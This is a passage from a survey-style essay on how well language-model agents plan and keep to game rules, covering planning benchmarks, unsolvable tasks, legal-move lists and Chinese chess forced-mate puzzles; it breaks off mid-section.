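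Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025, revised 2026) report more recent results in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They generated 360 new tasks in eight domains of the 2023 International Planning Competition and checked every plan with VAL. The tasks are far larger than those above, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld. For comparison, they ran conventional planning programs, which search for a plan systematically, with a limit of 30 minutes per task. The second column of results is for tasks in which random strings replace all the meaningful names, so that `drive` might become `xq7f`, a change that does not affect conventional planners.

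| System | Solved, normal names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4.1, which is newer than GPT-4o but also lacks long reasoning, solved 20 tasks, while GPT-5 solved 205. The longest successful plan, written by GPT-5, had 1,729 steps. A model that can write such a plan without an impossible action can keep track of preconditions, at least in domains with a repetitive pattern. Results varied more in other domains. In Rovers, where vehicles gather data and samples, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 of 45 tasks and the best conventional planner solved 34.

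Memory of familiar puzzles may explain part of the success. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised Blocksworld, Sokoban and two other domains from their structure, despite the random names. In the other four domains, which it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer tasks in total with random names than with normal ones. The language models also needed large clusters of graphics chips, while the conventional planners typically needed seconds on one processor core.

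In mid-2025, *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025) concluded that even the best models did not plan robustly. By the end of the year, *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97% on four sets of tasks from PlanBench, an older and easier benchmark. GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6% on its own and 91.6% inside a pipeline built around PDDL, so a formal model still helped the smaller system considerably.

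Plan quality has also improved. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.0 often finds Blocksworld plans that are the shortest possible or close to it. Corrêa and colleagues found that the Gemini models often used a cruder method, putting every block on the table and rebuilding the towers from scratch. Their test accepted any plan that worked, so it did little to encourage shorter plans.

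Corrêa and colleagues asked only for whole plans, so we don't yet know how much worse reasoning models would do if they had to act step by step and one impossible action ended the run. I expect a smaller drop than GPT-4o's, since reasoning models make fewer precondition errors, but testing the same models in both settings would show whether that's right.

### When the instruction leaves out the state

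The planning tasks above spell out the whole starting position, but in most games and most practical work, the agent has to discover facts that determine whether an action is possible. *Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that models skipped preconditions that people usually leave unsaid, such as standing up before walking.

*GroundAct* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests this weakness on a larger scale, with 16,592 tasks in simulated rooms described in text. For example, an agent told to clear a workbench may find a mug it can lift, a 50 kg cable spool that needs a second agent, and a stain that needs a cloth. The instruction includes none of these constraints. Success falls from 85–96% when the instruction fully specifies the action to 29–53% when whether the action is feasible depends on a state the instruction omits.

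The results by category are less stark. These are the ranges for the ten models that Wang and colleagues treat as the frontier group:

| Category | Example | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Direct command | Put a named cup on a named table | 85.2–96.6% |
| Implicit collaboration | Move a table too heavy for one agent | 77.5–92.5% |
| Tool use | Clean a table without a cleaning tool in hand | 73.4–89.9% |
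| Compound reasoning | Clean the heaviest table | 54.1–79.4% |
| Attribute reasoning | Move the heaviest cup | 41.9–77.8% |
| Compound collaboration | Repair a television, with a tool and a partner | 32.0–53.0% |

The 29–53% range matches only the last and hardest category. Its lower end comes from Qwen2.5-72B, a 2024 model outside the frontier group, and its upper end from Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 89.9% on tool use and 91.0% on implicit collaboration, two categories that depend on facts the instruction omits. An unstated constraint on its own therefore lowered the stronger models' scores fairly little, while comparing quantities or handling several constraints at once lowered them much more.

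Showing an agent the complete state did not always help. With a full map of the environment, Qwen2.5-72B's success at tool use rose from 56.4% to 84.0%, because it no longer had to search for the tools, but its success at implicit collaboration fell from 65.4% to 42.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model missed the one fact that mattered, the object's weight, among irrelevant details. Raising the low rate of state queries in the October 2026 study may therefore not be enough if the agent can't pick out what is relevant.

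### Tasks with no solution

An agent that recognises an impossible goal can save its remaining resources. In the October 2026 study by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, models correctly declared unsolvable tasks unsolvable in only 32 of 360 episodes (8.9%). Of the 22 correct declarations in the whole-plan setting, 13 came from a single Gripper task in which the robot could never pick anything up. In the acting setting, about nine in ten of the missed cases ended with an impossible action. The models wrongly declared a solvable task unsolvable once in 1,440 episodes. Both the detection rate and the false-claim rate are needed, because an agent that called every task unsolvable would detect all the impossible ones.

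A model that plans well may still fail to recognise unsolvable tasks. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues cite a 2024 result in which OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, recognised only 27% of unsolvable Blocksworld tasks. Training can improve detection. In *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025), a model with 4 billion parameters learned to detect 87.5% of unsolvable problems, more than much larger DeepSeek and Gemini models. However, the training and test problems came from the same collection, and the model only had to answer a question, not abandon a plan it had already begun.

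Unsolvable tasks are useful only when the designer knows they are unsolvable, as a dispute in 2025 showed. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle at increasing sizes and checked every move with a simulator. Accuracy on each puzzle fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. The Apple researchers took this as evidence of a basic limit on the models' reasoning, and the paper drew wide press coverage.

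One of the puzzles was a river crossing in which pairs, each made up of an actor and a talent agent, had to cross in a small boat. No actor could be with another actor's agent unless their own agent was present. The boat held two people when there were up to three pairs, and three people when there were more. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that the puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three. The test had scored every attempt at these unsolvable puzzles as a failure, so part of the reported collapse was inevitable whatever moves the models produced.

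A short search would have revealed the problem. With six pairs, each of the 12 people and the boat can be on either bank, so there are at most 2¹³ = 8,192 arrangements. An ordinary computer can search them almost instantly.

Although Lawsen's reply is correct about the river crossing, it has weaknesses too. Lawsen claims that the models scored zero for correctly recognising that the puzzles were impossible but provides no transcripts to show this, and the low detection rates above are a reason to doubt it. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes Lawsen as saying that the piece, written largely by Claude, was meant as satire.

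Shojaee and colleagues later restricted the puzzle to fewer than six pairs. They maintain that their conclusion stands because the models mostly failed from three pairs onward. The three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 moves, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically made its first mistake at about the fourth. The impossible puzzles therefore invalidated the results for six or more pairs but not the failures on smaller puzzles.

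The two sides also disagreed about the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of *N* disks between pegs and needs at least 2^*N* − 1 moves. Lawsen argued that models cut their answers short because the full list of moves is so long. But the failures began at seven or eight disks, well within the output limit, and with eight disks the first wrong move came at around move 40 of 255, too early to be explained by saving space. Lawsen also found that models could write a short program to solve 15 disks, which shows they knew the method, but carrying it out for hundreds of steps is a different skill.

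*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only river crossings that have a solution. A crossing can be solved if the boat holds at least four people, or if there are at most 2*k* − 1 pairs for a boat that holds *k*. The model reliably solved a crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. The original test added pairs to make the puzzle steadily harder, but this took it from hard puzzles to impossible ones.

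The Tower of Hanoi results held up better. Gemini still failed at around eight disks even when it had to produce only a few moves at a time, so the length of the answer alone did not explain the failure. When two copies of the model took turns, they mostly avoided illegal moves but went back and forth between the same positions without finishing.

A designer can prove that a task is solvable by producing one plan that the validator accepts. Wang and colleagues did this by replaying expert solutions in their simulator, and after all their checks they kept 1,500 of 2,100 candidate scenarios. Proving that a task is unsolvable requires an exhaustive search of the reachable states or an argument like the one about the server that holds two buckets. If a planner times out after 30 minutes, the task could still be solvable or unsolvable. Tasks whose status remains unknown should be excluded from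 the success rate, since a failure on one of them could be the agent's fault or the designer's.

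## Experiments that give the agent a list of legal moves

In the October 2026 planning study, most failed acting episodes ended with an impossible action. Those agents may also have been bad at choosing between possible actions, but their episodes ended too early to tell. Designers can test this with a legal-move list, which contains every valid action in the current state. They can show the list in the prompt and still let the agent answer with something else, or they can prevent invalid actions by having the harness accept only items on the list.

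Either way, the designer changes the interface but not the model. Comparing results with and without the list isolates the list's effect only if nothing else changes, and most of these studies changed something else too.

### A new game with predictions written in advance

The most careful experiment with an enforced list of legal moves is Lucca's study of hexfolk, an island game in which a player cannot train a warrior while another is standing in the capital. Lucca wrote down about twenty questions, each with an expected answer, before running the games that would answer them. The prompts and scripted players were developed on one set of seeds, and the test games used another. Every pair of players played each map twice, switching sides for the second game.

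The predictions deserve some trust, but not complete trust. Lucca recorded them in a personal code repository rather than an outside registry, and rewrote its history before release to remove the results of individual games. Some predictions were also safe, such as the ranking of the scripted players, which matched what 600 development games had already shown. However, the main prediction about language models was wrong, and Lucca reports it as refuted.

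Five reference players, none of which uses a language model, show how hard the game is:

| Player | How it chooses | Result over 200 games |
|---|---|---|
| `search` | Plays promising moves forward five turns and compares the outcomes | Beat `greedy-normal` in 91% |
| `greedy-normal` | The game's own built-in opponent | Beat `rule` in 65%, lost 32% |
| `rule` | Follows a few lines of priorities: capture, attack if it wins, guard cities, harvest, and so on | Beat `lookahead` in 69%, lost 30% |
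| `lookahead` | Tries each legal action and keeps the one with the best immediate position | Beat `random` in 97%, lost 3% |
| `random` | Picks any legal action with equal probability | |

`rule` beat `lookahead`, which suggests that a coherent plan matters more in hexfolk than picking the best-looking next move. `rule` is therefore a harder opponent than you would expect from its short length.

### Perfect validity and almost no wins

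Lucca tested two small language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3B, in two versions. The free-text version receives the rules and the board state and writes an action. The list version also receives a numbered list of the legal actions and can only answer with one of the numbers.

When the models answered in free text, 98% of both models' decisions were invalid. The referee turned each of these into `end_turn`, so the agents hardly played, and they lost all 200 games against `random` and `rule`. With the list, neither model made an invalid move, but they still lost all 100 games against `rule` and most of their games against `random`. Llama won 5 of its 50 games against `random` (10%, with a 95% interval of 4–21%) and Ministral won 1 of 50 (2%, interval 0.4–10.5%). Lucca had predicted that the agents given the list would beat the random player.

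The list improved the agents' play. With it, Llama beat its free-text version 41 games to 5, and Ministral beat its own 38 to 10. But the free-text agents passed in about 98% of their decisions, so even with the list, Ministral lost ten games to an opponent that almost never moved.

Lucca also tested two decision models, Google's gemini-decision, released in November 2026, and Bespoke Labs' Nimble. Decision models return a probability for each option they are given instead of writing text, so the harness can pass them the list of legal moves and play the one with the highest probability. The table also includes two language models that ran on Lucca's own hardware. Each agent played 50 games against each opponent.

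| Agent choosing from the list | Wins against `random` | Wins against `rule` | Actions per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 2% | 0% | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, local copy | 4% | 0% | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, hosted | 10% | 0% | 0.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, local copy | 30% | 0% | 2.7 |
| gemini-decision | 80% | 0% | 1.8 |
| Nimble | 100% | 40% | 5.0 |

(The last column leaves out `end_turn`. For the two local models it covers games against `random` only.)

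None of these agents made an illegal move, so they would all have the same valid-action rate, yet their win rates against the random player ranged from 2% to 100%. Some results were too close to show which player is stronger: Qwen had 15 wins, 20 losses and 15 draws against `random`, and Nimble had 20 wins and 27 losses against `rule`. Nimble also beat `lookahead` 32 games to 18, while gemini-decision lost to it 38 to 11.

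Neither decision model looks strong compared with the best script, `search`, which beat `rule` in 95% of games but never played the decision models directly. The script takes about 61 milliseconds per move and makes no model calls, while Nimble called its model about 136 times per game.

The study left out frontier models because the budget did not cover them, so its results can't be used to estimate how well the strongest models of late 2026 would play hexfolk. The results do show that a model can follow every rule and still play worse than chance.

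### Do short turns explain the losses?

A player in hexfolk may take up to 20 actions in a turn and normally stops by choosing `end_turn`. Lucca replayed the logs and found that the two hosted language models stopped very early. Llama took 0.93 other actions per turn, so just over half of its choices were `end_turn`. For Ministral the share was 71%. The random player ends its turn only when chance picks that option, so it took 2.8 other actions per turn. It moved its units more and spent its money, ending its turns with a median of 6 stars, against 20 for Llama and 32 for Ministral.

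This is a plausible explanation, since a player wins hexfolk by expanding and capturing. But Lucca found the pattern after the games and presents it as a hypothesis, and several of the study's own results don't fit it well:

- Qwen took about as many actions per turn as the random player and still did not beat it.
- gemini-decision took fewer actions per turn than the random player and beat it in 40 games out of 50.
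- The `rule` player held a median of 18 unspent stars in its games against the two hosted models, almost as many as Llama, and won every one of them. (It may simply have had a larger income.)

Short turns probably hurt Ministral, which took less than one action every two turns. For the others, the choice of action must also matter. A direct test would be to refuse `end_turn` until the agent has taken three other actions, if that many are available, and see whether it wins more often.

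### The order of the list

When a model chooses from a list of legal moves, it may favour an option because of its position in the list, a possible weakness that free text does not have. In the main experiment, `end_turn` always came last, and the actions at the top were usually moves for the first unit. To check whether this order caused the losses, Lucca had the two local models play `random` again with the list reshuffled at every decision.

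| Model | Order | Wins–losses–draws | Chose first option | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed | 2–30–18 | 66.2% | 27.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Shuffled | 9–20–21 | 62.4% | 22.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Fixed | 15–20–15 | 42.5% | 24.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Shuffled | 11–28–11 | 21.4% | 16.7% |

Llama strongly favours the first action listed. Even in shuffled lists of more than 30 actions, it chose the first one 43% of the time, compared with 3% expected by chance. Qwen's preference was much weaker. Neither model favoured the last position once the lists were shuffled, so they did not choose `end_turn` often because it was at the bottom. Against the random player, `end_turn` made up 38% of Llama's choices in the fixed order and 40% in the shuffled order. Qwen's share rose from 27% to 47%, the opposite of what Lucca had predicted.

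Lucca's conclusion that small models restricted to legal moves lose to `random` whatever order the moves are listed in is a little too strong for Llama. With the list shuffled, Llama's interval overlaps the random player's, so by the study's own standard the two can no longer be separated. Llama's improvement from 2 wins to 9 is also borderline (an exact test gives a *p*-value of about 0.05), so the original order may have caused some of Llama's losses.

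Shuffling the list might help Llama because Llama picked the first item in more than 60% of its decisions. An agent that always picks the first item of a shuffled list is playing at random, so shuffling should have made Llama's play more random. That would be an improvement, since Llama was doing worse than a random player.

The control did not include Ministral, which chose the last option 71% of the time in the fixed order and had the worst record against `random`. A bias towards the end of the list is hardest to rule out for this model.

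### Small models that always beat a random player

*RuleSmith* (2026) reports an apparently opposite result. It balances games automatically by having two language models play each other many times while an optimiser adjusts prices, damage and other parameters until each side wins about half the games. In its test game, CivMini, an Empire of farmers and soldiers faces Nomads with cavalry on a 7-by-7 grid. A player wins by destroying the enemy city or having the higher score after 16 turns.

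To check that the models were competent, the researchers had two versions of InternVL3.5, with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters, play against an agent that chooses legal actions at random. These models were about the same size as Lucca's. Both won 100 games out of 100 as either faction.

The prompt alone could explain this. Before each decision, a program works out recommended actions from the positions on the board and prints them under the heading "COPY THESE EXACT ACTIONS". On the Empire's first turn, for example, the prompt contains complete commands to train a soldier, gather resources with the farmer and move the existing soldier. The model can play sensibly by repeating them. In hexfolk, `rule`, which is only a few lines long, beat the random player in 98% of games, so a model that copied decent scripted advice should also win nearly always. *RuleSmith* includes no run in which the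 model plays without this guide, and none in which a program follows the guide's advice without a model.

The game engine also helps the agent by replacing any missing, unreadable or illegal action for a unit with a legal one. It chooses attacking if possible, then gathering, then moving, then passing. An agent that wrote only gibberish would therefore attack whenever it could, which might be enough to beat a random player. The published rejection rates, 3.3% for the larger model and 4.6% for the smaller, don't show how much this mattered, because they leave out the replies that the engine had already replaced. They count actions that became impossible during the turn, such as when another unit had already taken the tile.

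CivMini also prevents a model from ending its turn too soon, because every unit gets one action each turn and there is no `end_turn` command. A model can still tell a unit to pass, but the prompt urges it to attack. The small models in hexfolk, by contrast, received the rules without strategic advice and had to decide when to stop.

The games and models also differ, and these studies can't show how much each difference contributes. The guide is probably the largest factor, but the model also affects the result. Against a scripted opponent, the 8-billion-parameter agent won 62–78% of its games and the smaller one 54–69%, depending on the faction and rules. Three of the researchers played against the agents and won 55 of 60 games against the smaller model and 48 of 60 against the larger. An agent could therefore beat a random player every time and still play fairly weakly.

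The two studies do not contradict each other, because they tested different agents. Lucca gave small models a bare list of legal moves, while *RuleSmith* tested them with a prompt that already contained a reasonable choice. Running CivMini without the guide, or adding the `rule` player's preferred move to the hexfolk prompt, would show whether the advice explains the difference in results.

### A list that seemed to make a puzzle harder

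Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, found that every model they tested did as badly with a list of legal moves as without one, or worse. An ideal agent should never do worse with the list, because it only adds information. They tested the models on the 8-puzzle, in which a player slides eight numbered tiles around a 3-by-3 grid with one gap until the numbers are in order. The hardest starting positions need 31 moves.

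In the basic version, a model had to write out a complete solution, and a program checked each move. GPT-5-Thinking solved between 8% and 30% of 50 puzzles in a single attempt, depending on the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini solved few, and Llama 3.1 8B solved none. Illegal moves were a common cause of failure, so Schepanowski and Ling then gave the model a list of legal moves at each step, along with the current board and its own previous move. The model replied with one move at a time and had up to 50 moves per puzzle.

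No model solved any puzzle in this condition. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier board in every run, which ended the run. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 92% of runs and Llama in 86%. GPT-5-mini usually avoided this, but it made about 47 legal moves per puzzle on average and ended only about six steps closer to the solution, measured by how far the tiles were from their places.

Schepanowski and Ling conclude that the models plan poorly even when they don't have to work out which moves are legal. The loops support this to some extent, because the prompt told the models not to undo their previous move. A player who obeys that instruction needs at least 12 moves to return to an earlier board, by sending the gap three times around the same two-by-two block. A shorter loop means the model broke the instruction. Longer loops are more excusable, since the model could see only the current board.

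But the experiment changed other things besides adding the list. In the basic version, the model gave one answer for the whole puzzle, and two of the three prompts invited it to reason in writing first. With the list, it had to reply with only a number and start over at each move. If GPT-5-Thinking worked out a good 20-move solution before its first reply, only the first move was kept, and it might have begun a different solution on the next call. The prompt also told the model to choose the move that makes the most progress, which can be bad advice in a puzzle where tiles often have to leave their correct places to let others pass.

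The same model, GPT-5-Thinking, solved 68% of the puzzles in another condition, where it got up to three more attempts, each continuing from the last valid board, plus a description of its error and the length of the shortest solution. Its successful solutions took about 24 minutes and 75,000 tokens on average. The 0% result with the list therefore measures how well a series of separate calls, with almost no shared memory, can carry out a plan that none of them wrote down, rather than how well the model can plan in general.

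A fairer test would keep the list but let the model write notes and reread them on the next call. All four models are also old. GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro date from 2025, and later reasoning models have solved far larger planning tasks when they could write the whole plan at once.

### Showing the list without enforcing it

An earlier study, *LMAct* (Ruoss, Pardo and colleagues, 2025), tested the weaker use of the list, in which the agent sees the legal moves but can ignore them. It ran models from 2024 on six simple tasks, mainly to find out whether they could learn from recorded games by expert players. For most tasks, each model played 100 episodes with the legal actions shown and 100 with them hidden. The models received only one expert demonstration and no explanation of the rules.

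The table gives some of the scores from runs without written reasoning. In chess and tic-tac-toe, a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Scores for Phoenix, an Atari shooting game, are the game's own points.

| Game | Model | List hidden | List shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe, text board | o1 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Tic-tac-toe, text board | GPT-4o | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Chess, text board | o1 | −0.98 | −0.85 |
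| Chess, record of moves | GPT-4o | −0.63 | −0.88 |
| Phoenix, images | o1 | 29.0 | 23.0 |
| Phoenix, images | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 42.8 | 8.1 |

In tic-tac-toe with a text board, a list of legal moves raised the scores of all eight models, whether or not they reasoned in writing. In chess, the list usually helped a little, though every model still lost most of its games to a deliberately weakened chess program. It did not help GPT-4o when the model received the game as a standard record of moves. GPT-4o may have been better at continuing a familiar kind of text than at choosing from a list.

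When the models did not reason in writing, the list of legal moves lowered the Phoenix scores of all five that could play the game. Illegal actions were already rare without the list, so it had almost nothing to correct. It is unclear why the scores fell.

All of these comparisons are harder to interpret because the referee program replaced each illegal action with a random legal one. A model that often broke the rules therefore played partly at random, and the list could change its score simply by reducing the number of random moves. That might help or hurt, depending on whether the model's own legal moves were better than random ones, and in hexfolk they sometimes weren't.

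Models varied in how well they kept to the list. The Gemini 1.5 models often gave illegal chess moves even when shown the legal ones, but DeepSeek-V3's illegal moves almost disappeared when Liu and colleagues listed the legal ones in its chess prompt.

How much a list could help also depends on how often the agent breaks the rules without it. Ruoss and colleagues found illegal-action rates of roughly 40% to 90% in crosswords, where, for example, a word of the wrong length was illegal. In tic-tac-toe, the Gemini 1.5 models played mostly legal moves when the board was given as text, but up to about 60% of their moves were illegal when it was given as an image. The rate can vary just as much within one game. In *LUDOBENCH*, Qwen-Plus broke the rules far more often when the dice would carry a piece past the finish, so a list would help most there.

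### What the list takes out of the test

When the harness enforces a legal-move list, the score depends on how well the agent chooses between valid actions. The agent no longer has to remember the rules, track which tiles are occupied or check whether it has enough resources for a move, because the engine does this before the agent replies. A good score with the list is therefore no evidence that the agent could manage without it. Such a list can't be provided for many practical tasks. It was impractical even for the crosswords used by Ruoss and colleagues, who would have had to list every word of the right length.

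A list of legal moves also makes some failures to meet preconditions harder to see. When a warrior occupies the capital, a free-text agent that writes `train warrior` gets an error, which the log records. An agent with a list isn't offered `train warrior` until the first warrior moves out, so it has to infer that moving the warrior would add the option. If it doesn't, its army never grows, but the log shows only valid moves. Training made up 3% of the actions of Lucca's two hosted language models, compared with 11% for Nimble. The random player also trained in only 3% of its actions, so a low share may reflect a lack of preference for training as much as a failure to infer how to make it available.

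To separate rule-following from choice, an experiment needs at least two versions of the same agent, one with an enforced list and one without, with the same memory, advice and opportunity to reason. The experimenter should shuffle the list at every decision and record how often the agent picks each position. A random player should also choose from the same list. Without that comparison in hexfolk, Llama's drop from 98% invalid decisions to none would have looked like a success.

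## Carrying a plan through to the end

Most games take more than one good choice to win. A plan can be a list of actions if there is no opponent, but otherwise it must branch to answer every possible reply. A player has a forced win if some move either wins immediately or leaves the player with a forced win after every reply. An agent can find the first move of a forced win without knowing the rest, perhaps because the move looks natural.

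Positions with a known forced win make it possible to measure this difference. If an agent starts from such a position in a game without dice or hidden cards and fails to win, we know it could have won. A loss in a full game doesn't show whether the agent ever had a chance to win.

### Chinese chess puzzles with a forced win

*Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* presents XiangqiBench, a set of 119 Chinese chess endgames from classical treatises. The agent plays Red and must checkmate Black. The researchers included a position only if a chess engine, or in a few cases a search through checking moves, found a forced mate. They also checked every position by hand. Because the searches had time or depth limits, the results are strong evidence of a forced win but not a formal proof. The mates take 3 to 11 plies, with a median of 9. A ply is one move by one side, so 9 plies are five moves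 by Red and four replies.

The same engine plays Black, so the agent can't rely on Black to blunder. Red usually has no time for a slow move either, because in 106 of the positions Black could force mate if it were Black's turn.

In one five-ply Chinese chess puzzle, Red's winning line starts with a horse move that leaves Black's general only one escape. Red then sacrifices a rook, which a Black horse has to capture. A cannon captures by jumping over exactly one piece, and the capture puts the Black horse where Red's cannon needs that piece, so the cannon gives mate. Qwen 3.7 Max worked out the whole line before its first move and won with it. DeepSeek V4 Pro played the same first move and got the same reply, but then moved its rook to a different square and wrongly stated that this gave check. Black mated it on the next move.

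Twelve models played each of the 119 positions three times in each of two settings, for a total of 8,568 trials. In the Sighted setting, the agent receives the board and the legal moves after every move, and it can try out a line of play on a copy of the board. Under Restricted observation, the agent sees the board once and then has to track the position from the moves.

### The right first move and then a loss

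In the Sighted setting, the agents played the engine's preferred first move in 26.1% of trials, compared with 3.3% expected from random legal moves. But they won only 13.9% of the trials they started with that move (155 of 1,117), and 0.8% of the trials they started with any other move.

| Model | Played the reference first move | Won |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.1% | 22.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 42.9% | 9.0% |

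A test that scored only the first move would rate these two models as nearly equal, although Gemini won more than twice as often.

The 26.1% is also less impressive than the comparison with random moves suggests. About 11% of the legal first moves give check, or roughly three per position, and the winning move in a puzzle like this is often a check. An agent that picked a check at random might therefore find the reference move in roughly a quarter to a third of the positions. The strongest models heavily favour checks, which made up more than 95% of the first moves by Gemini and GPT-5.5. Some agents probably found the reference move only through a habit of playing checks.

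The success rate fell quickly as the mates got longer. Averaged over the 12 models, it was 11.1% for mates in 5 plies, 6.1% for 7, 2.9% for 9 and 1.8% for 11. Agents rarely recovered from a mistake. Of the 178 Sighted wins, 142 took exactly the number of plies the engine had recorded, while the median failed trial lasted six plies. When Black was threatening mate in one, 23.8% of trials ended after one move by each side because the agent neither stopped the threat nor gave a check that held Black off.

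Two flaws affect these results. The engine couldn't load two of the positions, so a weaker rule-based program defended them. They accounted for 39 of the 178 Sighted wins, and without them the average success rate falls from 4.2% to about 3.3%. The software also reported after every move that neither side was in check, even when one was. This didn't change which side won a given sequence of moves, but the agents might have played differently with correct information.

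### Forfeits and the hidden board

Some agents lost games without being outplayed. Qwen 3.7 Max did so most often, but it still had the third-best Sighted record. Of the 117 Sighted forfeits for a bad or missing command, 12 came from illegal moves and 105 from replies that contained no command. So at least 79 of Qwen's 91 forfeits were for missing commands, which are weak evidence of how well it plays chess.

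Under Restricted observation, illegal moves became the main cause of forfeits, with 1,178 compared with 6 for missing commands. The average success rate fell from 4.15% to 1.82%. The prompt had also changed, so these results don't establish that the models can't keep a board in memory. The Restricted prompt described the standard opening position, although the first message showed the actual endgame. Of the illegal moves that agents tried on their first turn, 70.5% would have been legal from the standard opening. Mistral Large 3 and MiniMax M2.5 each forfeited more than 300 of their 357 trials before making a move.

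The researchers ran a second experiment, with one accurate prompt and a corrected check message, to separate the effect of the missing board from that of the prompt. They tested each of the two strongest models on 20 or 21 positions it had already won at least once. The commands in the table let the agent view the board, list the legal moves and try out a sequence of moves.

| What the agent received | Gemini 3.1 Pro, trials won | GPT-5.5, trials won |
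|---|---|---|
| Board updates and commands | 48.3% | 39.7% |
| Board updates only | 33.3% | 25.4% |
| Commands only | 35.0% | 34.9% |
| Neither | 41.7% | 38.1% |
| Original Restricted setting, same positions | 20.0% | 9.5% |

Both models did almost as well without updates or commands as with both, and at least twice as well as in the original Restricted setting. Most of their drop in that setting therefore came from something other than the hidden board, and the misleading prompt is an obvious possible cause. The experiment did not include the weaker models, so they may really have lost track of the pieces.

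### Lines that the agent tries out in advance

The command for trying out a line checks whether the moves are legal, but the agent has to supply Black's replies as well as its own moves. This can show where the agent's expectations go wrong.

The program ran 6,749 lines of moves, and 32.3% stopped at an illegal move. Of the one-ply lines, 96.3% were legal, compared with 47.6% of lines with three or four plies and 37.4% of lines with five to eight. If every ply had a 96.3% chance of being legal, about 87% of the lines with three or four plies would have been legal. One likely reason for the gap is that the agent can copy the first move from the list of legal moves but has to imagine the board after that. The models also differed in the length of the lines they tried, and GPT-5.5, one of the strongest, mostly tried single moves.

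An agent could test a legal line and still guess the opponent's reply wrong. In 1,677 cases, an agent tried out a fully legal line that included a reply by Black and then played the line's first move. Black replied differently in 49.3% of these cases. Black may have had several equally good defences, so the agent's guess was not necessarily bad, but the agent no longer had a plan it had checked.

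Trying out lines still seems to help strong models. In the second experiment, Gemini and GPT-5.5 each did about 15 percentage points worse with board updates but no commands than with both, though the drop was statistically significant only for GPT-5.5. When they had both, the only command they used much was the one for trying out lines. But using it often doesn't indicate skill. In the main experiment, it made up 45% of Gemini's actions and 44% of DeepSeek V3.2's, and DeepSeek won only one of 357 trials.

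### Winning once and winning every time

A single win may be luck, even in a game without dice, because a model can choose different moves each time it plays the same position. (Games with random events add a further source of variation.) Two measures use repeated attempts to show how reliable an agent is. pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. If an agent wins *c* of its *n* trials on a position, the estimates for that position are

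pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, and is zero if *b* is larger than *a*. The benchmark's score is the average over all positions. The formulas consider every group of *k* trials that could be drawn from the *n* on record. With one win in three trials, for example, two of the three possible pairs contain the win, so pass@2 is 2/3. No pair contains two wins, so pass^2 is 0.

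Gemini 3.1 Pro, the leading model, won 79 of its 357 Sighted trials, or 22.1%. It won at least once on 46 of the 119 positions (a pass@3 of 38.7%) and all three times on 7 (a pass^3 of 5.9%).

If Gemini had an independent 22.1% chance in every trial on every position, pass@3 would be 1 − 0.779³, or about 53%, and pass^3 would be 0.221³, or about 1.1%. The full distribution shows the difference more clearly:

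| Wins in three trials | Positions observed | Positions expected at 22.1% everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73 | 56 |
| 1 | 20 | 48 |
| 2 | 19 | 14 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 |

Gemini had more complete failures and more perfect records than the simple model predicts, so its chances must differ between positions. A slightly richer model, in which Gemini has an even chance of winning on 53 positions and no chance on the other 66, fits almost exactly. It predicts one win on about 20 positions, two on about 20 and three on about 7. Gemini's real chances probably vary more smoothly, but three trials per position are too few to tell. Either way, Gemini has a decent chance on some puzzles, though it often fails on those too, and little or no chance on most. The 22.1% success rate is an average across all of them, not a roughly one-in-five chance on each.

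The pass@k measure is relevant when someone can check the results and keep the best attempt, but pass^k is closer to what matters when the agent gets one attempt at each task and has to succeed every time. A stable estimate of pass^k requires many puzzles. Gemini's pass^3 was zero in about half of the random samples of 10 drawn from the 119 puzzles.

### Long tasks in which the plan is supplied

An agent can also fail at a long task because it carries out a good plan badly. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* by giving models the plan and all the knowledge they needed. Each model received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn it got a word, looked up the number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time.

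The models still failed quickly. Without written reasoning, even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. Nearly all the models handled a single turn easily, but larger models lasted longer than smaller ones.

Small differences in accuracy can matter a lot here. Solving the earlier survival formula for the number of steps gives the length of task that a model can complete with probability *s*:

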